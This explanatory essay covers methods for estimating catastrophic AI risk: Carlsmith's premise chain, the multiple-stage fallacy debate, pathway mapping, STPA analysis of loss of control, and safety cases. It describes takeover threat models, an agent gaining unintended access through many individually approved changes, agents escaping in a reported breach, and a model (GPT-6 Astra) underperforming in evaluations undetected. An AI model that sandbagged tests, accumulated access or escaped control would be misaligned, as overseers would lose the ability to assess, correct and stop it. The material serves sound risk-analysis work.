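| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

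Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He gives the premise about alignment only 40% because a system can be imperfectly aligned as long as it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He also expects testing to reveal many problems before release. He gives the premise about humanity losing power 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from a takeover, and the world might respond in time.

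The table also shows why people need to state how severe a harm they are arguing about. On these numbers, the chance of more than $1 trillion of damage is 14%, almost three times the chance of an existential catastrophe. Damage on that scale would already exceed OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

Some premises affect the total much more than others. If the last premise, that losing power would be a catastrophe, were certain, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%. If the premise that alignment is hard were certain, the total would rise to about 13%. Research on how hard alignment is could therefore change the estimate far more than a debate about the last premise.

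Carlsmith acknowledges that his figures are unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, such as a developer releasing a dangerous system by accident.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which probabilities he changed. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, would double the total. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged would also give almost 10%.

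Several of these premises are too broad to test directly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces them with closely related claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Claude 4.6 often remarked during tests that it was being tested, which is relevant to that claim. The review lists separately the claim that misaligned systems will seek power, which needs its own evidence.

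### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks that step-by-step estimates often come out much too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who set out six stages that Donald Trump, the eventual winner, would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination.

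*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three-part explanation of the fallacy. First, people don't revise their view of the world enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If Trump has won the first few rounds, for example, he is a stronger candidate than the forecaster believed at the start. Second, people forget that there may be several routes to an outcome, so not every listed stage has to happen. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

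If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step of an argument a probability near one half, n steps give a result near 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies this to Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these two figures, so Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

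Soares' own estimates provide some evidence for the effect. He got 77% with a three-premise version of the argument, but his quick estimates for all six premises gave 69%, even though his opinion hadn't changed. The effect is small compared with the gap between his result and Carlsmith's. Soares gave the alignment premise 90% and the premise about humanity losing power 95%, while Carlsmith gave each 40%. Those two premises account for a fivefold difference in the result, out of a total difference of about thirteenfold. Soares could reply that 40% is the kind of middling number he objects to, but settling that would require examining the evidence on alignment rather than counting the premises.

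Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem by including a three-premise version in his report. Its probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is only weak support because, as he admits, he produced the shorter version after getting used to the longer one.

Soares suggests a stronger check: writing a chain for the opposite conclusion. For example, humanity's survival to 2070 might require at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these conditions had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly argues that framing the task as avoiding a catastrophe, instead of reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely, may bias estimates downwards.

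Carlsmith replies to Soares that survival may not need all three conditions. For example, people might solve an easy alignment problem in less than 20 years, or with a mediocre research culture. The comparison is still useful because one person's probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. If the two chains give 5% and 22.5%, at least one of them contains a mistake.

Carlsmith also points out that some claims do need many things to go right. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a tiny probability. If several steps share a common cause, he would make that cause a separate premise. In the hospital example, the first premise could be "the hospital is careless", and the two failures could follow from it. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that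 not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. But he takes part of the criticism seriously, and was considering changing the premise about humanity losing power, because a world with $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI may be much closer to a takeover than he had assumed.

The argument has continued with newer examples. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe:

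- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Better alignment methods work (70%).
- People shut the systems down after a near miss (60%).
- The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Each figure assumes the earlier protections have failed. The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger defends the method by saying that he has allowed for the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying enough.

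Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that calling the estimates conditional doesn't make them so. In his example, humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and someone who knows little about any particular year gives each one a cautious-looking 99% chance of survival. Multiplied together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction, which exaggerates the danger. Careless use of stages can therefore push an estimate in either direction.

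Harms also objects that the list leaves out other routes, such as a person using an obedient AI system to kill everyone. The blogger estimates these separately, at about 8%, which is about three times the 2.6% he gives the chain. Quoting only the 2.6% would therefore badly understate the danger he sees from AI.

jefftk, whose own estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) Yudkowsky had called a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy, defends splitting large questions into steps. He says that businesses do this routinely when they estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and that it works much better than guessing the total. But he agrees that it is hard to imagine having already seen the earlier steps come true. Businesses can also check their estimates against thousands of past visitors, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

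The chain rule is still correct, and the fallacy lies in how people choose the probabilities they put into it. A low result deserves more trust if the person has considered what they would learn about the world if the earlier steps happened, estimated the probability of other routes to the same outcome, and tried a chain of steps for the opposite conclusion.

### When branches share a step

Branches A and B of the example argument both depend on step 2, so anyone who estimates them separately and then combines the estimates can easily miscount the uncertainty they share.

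Take some invented numbers. Suppose the hacking ability that both branches need has a probability of 0.2. If it exists, each branch leads to catastrophe with a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. Each branch then has an overall probability of 0.1. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15

Adding the branches gives 0.20, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both happen. Treating them as independent from the start gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19. That is also too high, because neither branch can happen without the ability.

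The difference becomes much larger when new evidence arrives. If a test confirms the ability, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 0.15 to 0.75. Someone who thought the branches were unrelated might treat the result as evidence only about criminals, raise branch A to 0.5, leave branch B at 0.1, and get 0.55. If the test instead rules the ability out, both branches fall to zero.

The branches might not be independent even when the ability exists, because careless security could help both a gang and an agent that acts unprompted. With the same invented numbers, the total would be 0.10 if the two catastrophes always happened together and 0.20 if they never did.

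Ignoring a common cause therefore usually makes the result too low for a chain of steps, as with the careless hospitals, and too high for alternative routes.

### Mapping pathways

A chain shows only one route to a harm that may have many causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends drawing these causes as a flowchart. The analyst first identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence. For chemical and biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The analyst then adds other sources of risk and traces how they lead to the harm.

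Chin treats a capability as a hazard because it is dual-use and may never cause harm. In branch A, the hazard would be a model that can write working exploits, the event would be an attack that disables hospitals across a country, and the consequence would be the deaths of patients. Other boxes on the chart might include a gang with access to the model, machines without the latest updates, and hospitals that can't switch to paper records. Another arrow could lead from the model to an agent that attacks unprompted, which would make it easy to see the step that branches A and B share.

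This kind of flowchart doesn't need probabilities. Its main purpose is to show where somebody could intervene, whereas SaferAI's quantitative cyber model is meant to estimate the damage. In branch A, restricting access to the model would block one arrow, and keeping paper records would weaken another even if the attack succeeded.

Chin also classifies risks along seven dimensions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether the harm follows a linear path. Weapons risks are linear in this scheme. Other risks involve feedback loops or cascades, as when a small disruption brings down a tightly connected supply chain. Branch C has a feedback loop. A flowchart can show the loop, but five fixed probabilities can't describe it well because each round changes the conditions for the next.

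### When every part works and the system still fails

Engineers who study accidents in aviation and other dangerous industries have a more basic objection to chains, which is that an accident may come from the way several controls interact, even though none of them has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to AI. STAMP is a theory of accidents, and STPA is the method of analysis based on it.

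In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within certain limits, called safety constraints. Controllers, which can be people, organisations or machines, issue instructions and receive feedback about what happens. An STPA analysis works roughly as follows:

1. List the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their instructions and their feedback.
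3. Look for instructions that would be unsafe, for example because they come too late or not at all.
4. Work out how each of these could happen.

Suppose an AI agent proposes a hundred small changes to a company's software, and a reviewer correctly approves each one as harmless on its own. Together, the changes give the agent access to systems that nobody meant it to control. This happens because the process includes no check of their combined effect. A search for the step that failed might find nothing, since neither the agent nor the reviewer malfunctioned.

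*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap of this kind in a model of a typical AI developer that uses coding agents internally. The model is based on public documents. In it, code review examines individual changes but not the gradual weakening of security rules. The documents name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can reduce it, and they don't say who can pause one. A monitoring delay of 30 minutes might also be too long if an agent works quickly.

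Carlucci and colleagues argue that step-by-step probabilities don't work for loss of control. There is no established way to divide it into measurable steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no test of propensity mature enough to give reliable numbers. Traditional methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to broken parts, also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

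The Hugging Face breach supports their general point. The agents escaped through software flaws, which are easy to represent in a chain, but the weeks when staff saw warnings, repaired individual problems and restarted the tests are harder to represent this way. An analyst using STPA would ask who received each warning, what they believed about the agents and whether they had the authority to stop them.

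The method doesn't estimate how likely a loss is, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts could reach different results from the same documents. A missing name in a public document doesn't prove that nobody has the job. Barrett and colleagues examined only a simple type of control system and have not yet fully covered systems with several agents or AI that improves itself, so their work leaves out much of what worries people about branches B and C.

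The two approaches work best together. STPA can reveal premises that a chain has left out, such as "nobody with the authority to stop the agents learns about them in time". Analysts can then look for evidence about that premise and, if there is enough, give it a probability.

### Safety cases

A safety case also divides an argument into steps, but its conclusion is that a risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model isn't skilled enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They call this an inability argument. The template divides the main claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The claims concern four things:

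- **Risk models:** who might use the model to attack whom, and how.
- **Proxy tasks:** tests that stand in for the attacks.
- **Evaluation settings:** the tools, time and help that testers give the model.
- **Results:** how the model performs.

Suppose a developer is worried that an inexperienced gang could use its model to attack a hospital. As a proxy task, the developer gives the model ordinary hacking tools and a small simulated network to attack, and the model fails 50 times out of 50. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail every time in about 8% of such tests, and a 5% chance may be enough for a gang that can easily make many attempts.

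A critic can challenge each part of the case. The developer may have overlooked a more skilled attacker who needs help with only one step. The simulated network may be harder to attack than a real hospital, in which case the model's failure there proves little. A gang might also give the model better tools than the testers did. And the model may have failed on purpose, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected. The developer can use each objection to decide what to test next, which makes these objections much more useful than a general complaint that the model might be dangerous.

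The chain rule applies to safety cases too. If a case depends on five claims and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole case has only a 59% chance of holding. If any claim is false, the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, though that doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

A developer can no longer use an inability argument once the model succeeds at the proxy tasks. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did when it released Astra despite the model's Critical rating.

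### The example argument, step by step

Each question assumes that the earlier steps on the same route are true. The last row is the extra premise that branches B and C need.

| Step | Question it raises | Evidence that bears on it | Commonest false inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: the model writes software well | Can it solve new problems, or has it seen the answers? | Results on several sound benchmarks, with tasks newer than its training data | The model with the higher coding score is the better hacker |
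| Step 2: it can break into real systems | Can it get in while people are defending the system? | Tests of exploit development, cyber ranges with active defenders, confirmed intrusions | A model that takes over a simulated network can take over any network |
| Branch A: people use it to cause mass harm | Who would want to, what was stopping them, and could the victims recover in time? | How attackers use AI, how fast operators repair vital systems, how past outages ended | A very expensive attack is almost a deadly one |
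| Branch B: the system acts outside its instructions and nobody can stop it | Would it do this unprompted, and could it survive attempts to remove it? | Behaviour in realistic tasks, replication tests, how operators regained control after incidents | An agent that broke its instructions was beyond control |
| Branch C: it speeds up AI research until its successors outrun oversight | Does research speed up more than oversight does? | The pace of model improvement and its causes, the time that safety checks take | AI writes most of the code, so research must be going several times faster |
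| From a system beyond control to catastrophe | Would it do damage on that scale? | What the system is trying to do, which vital services it can reach, whether people can manage without them | Loss of control is the same thing as catastrophe |
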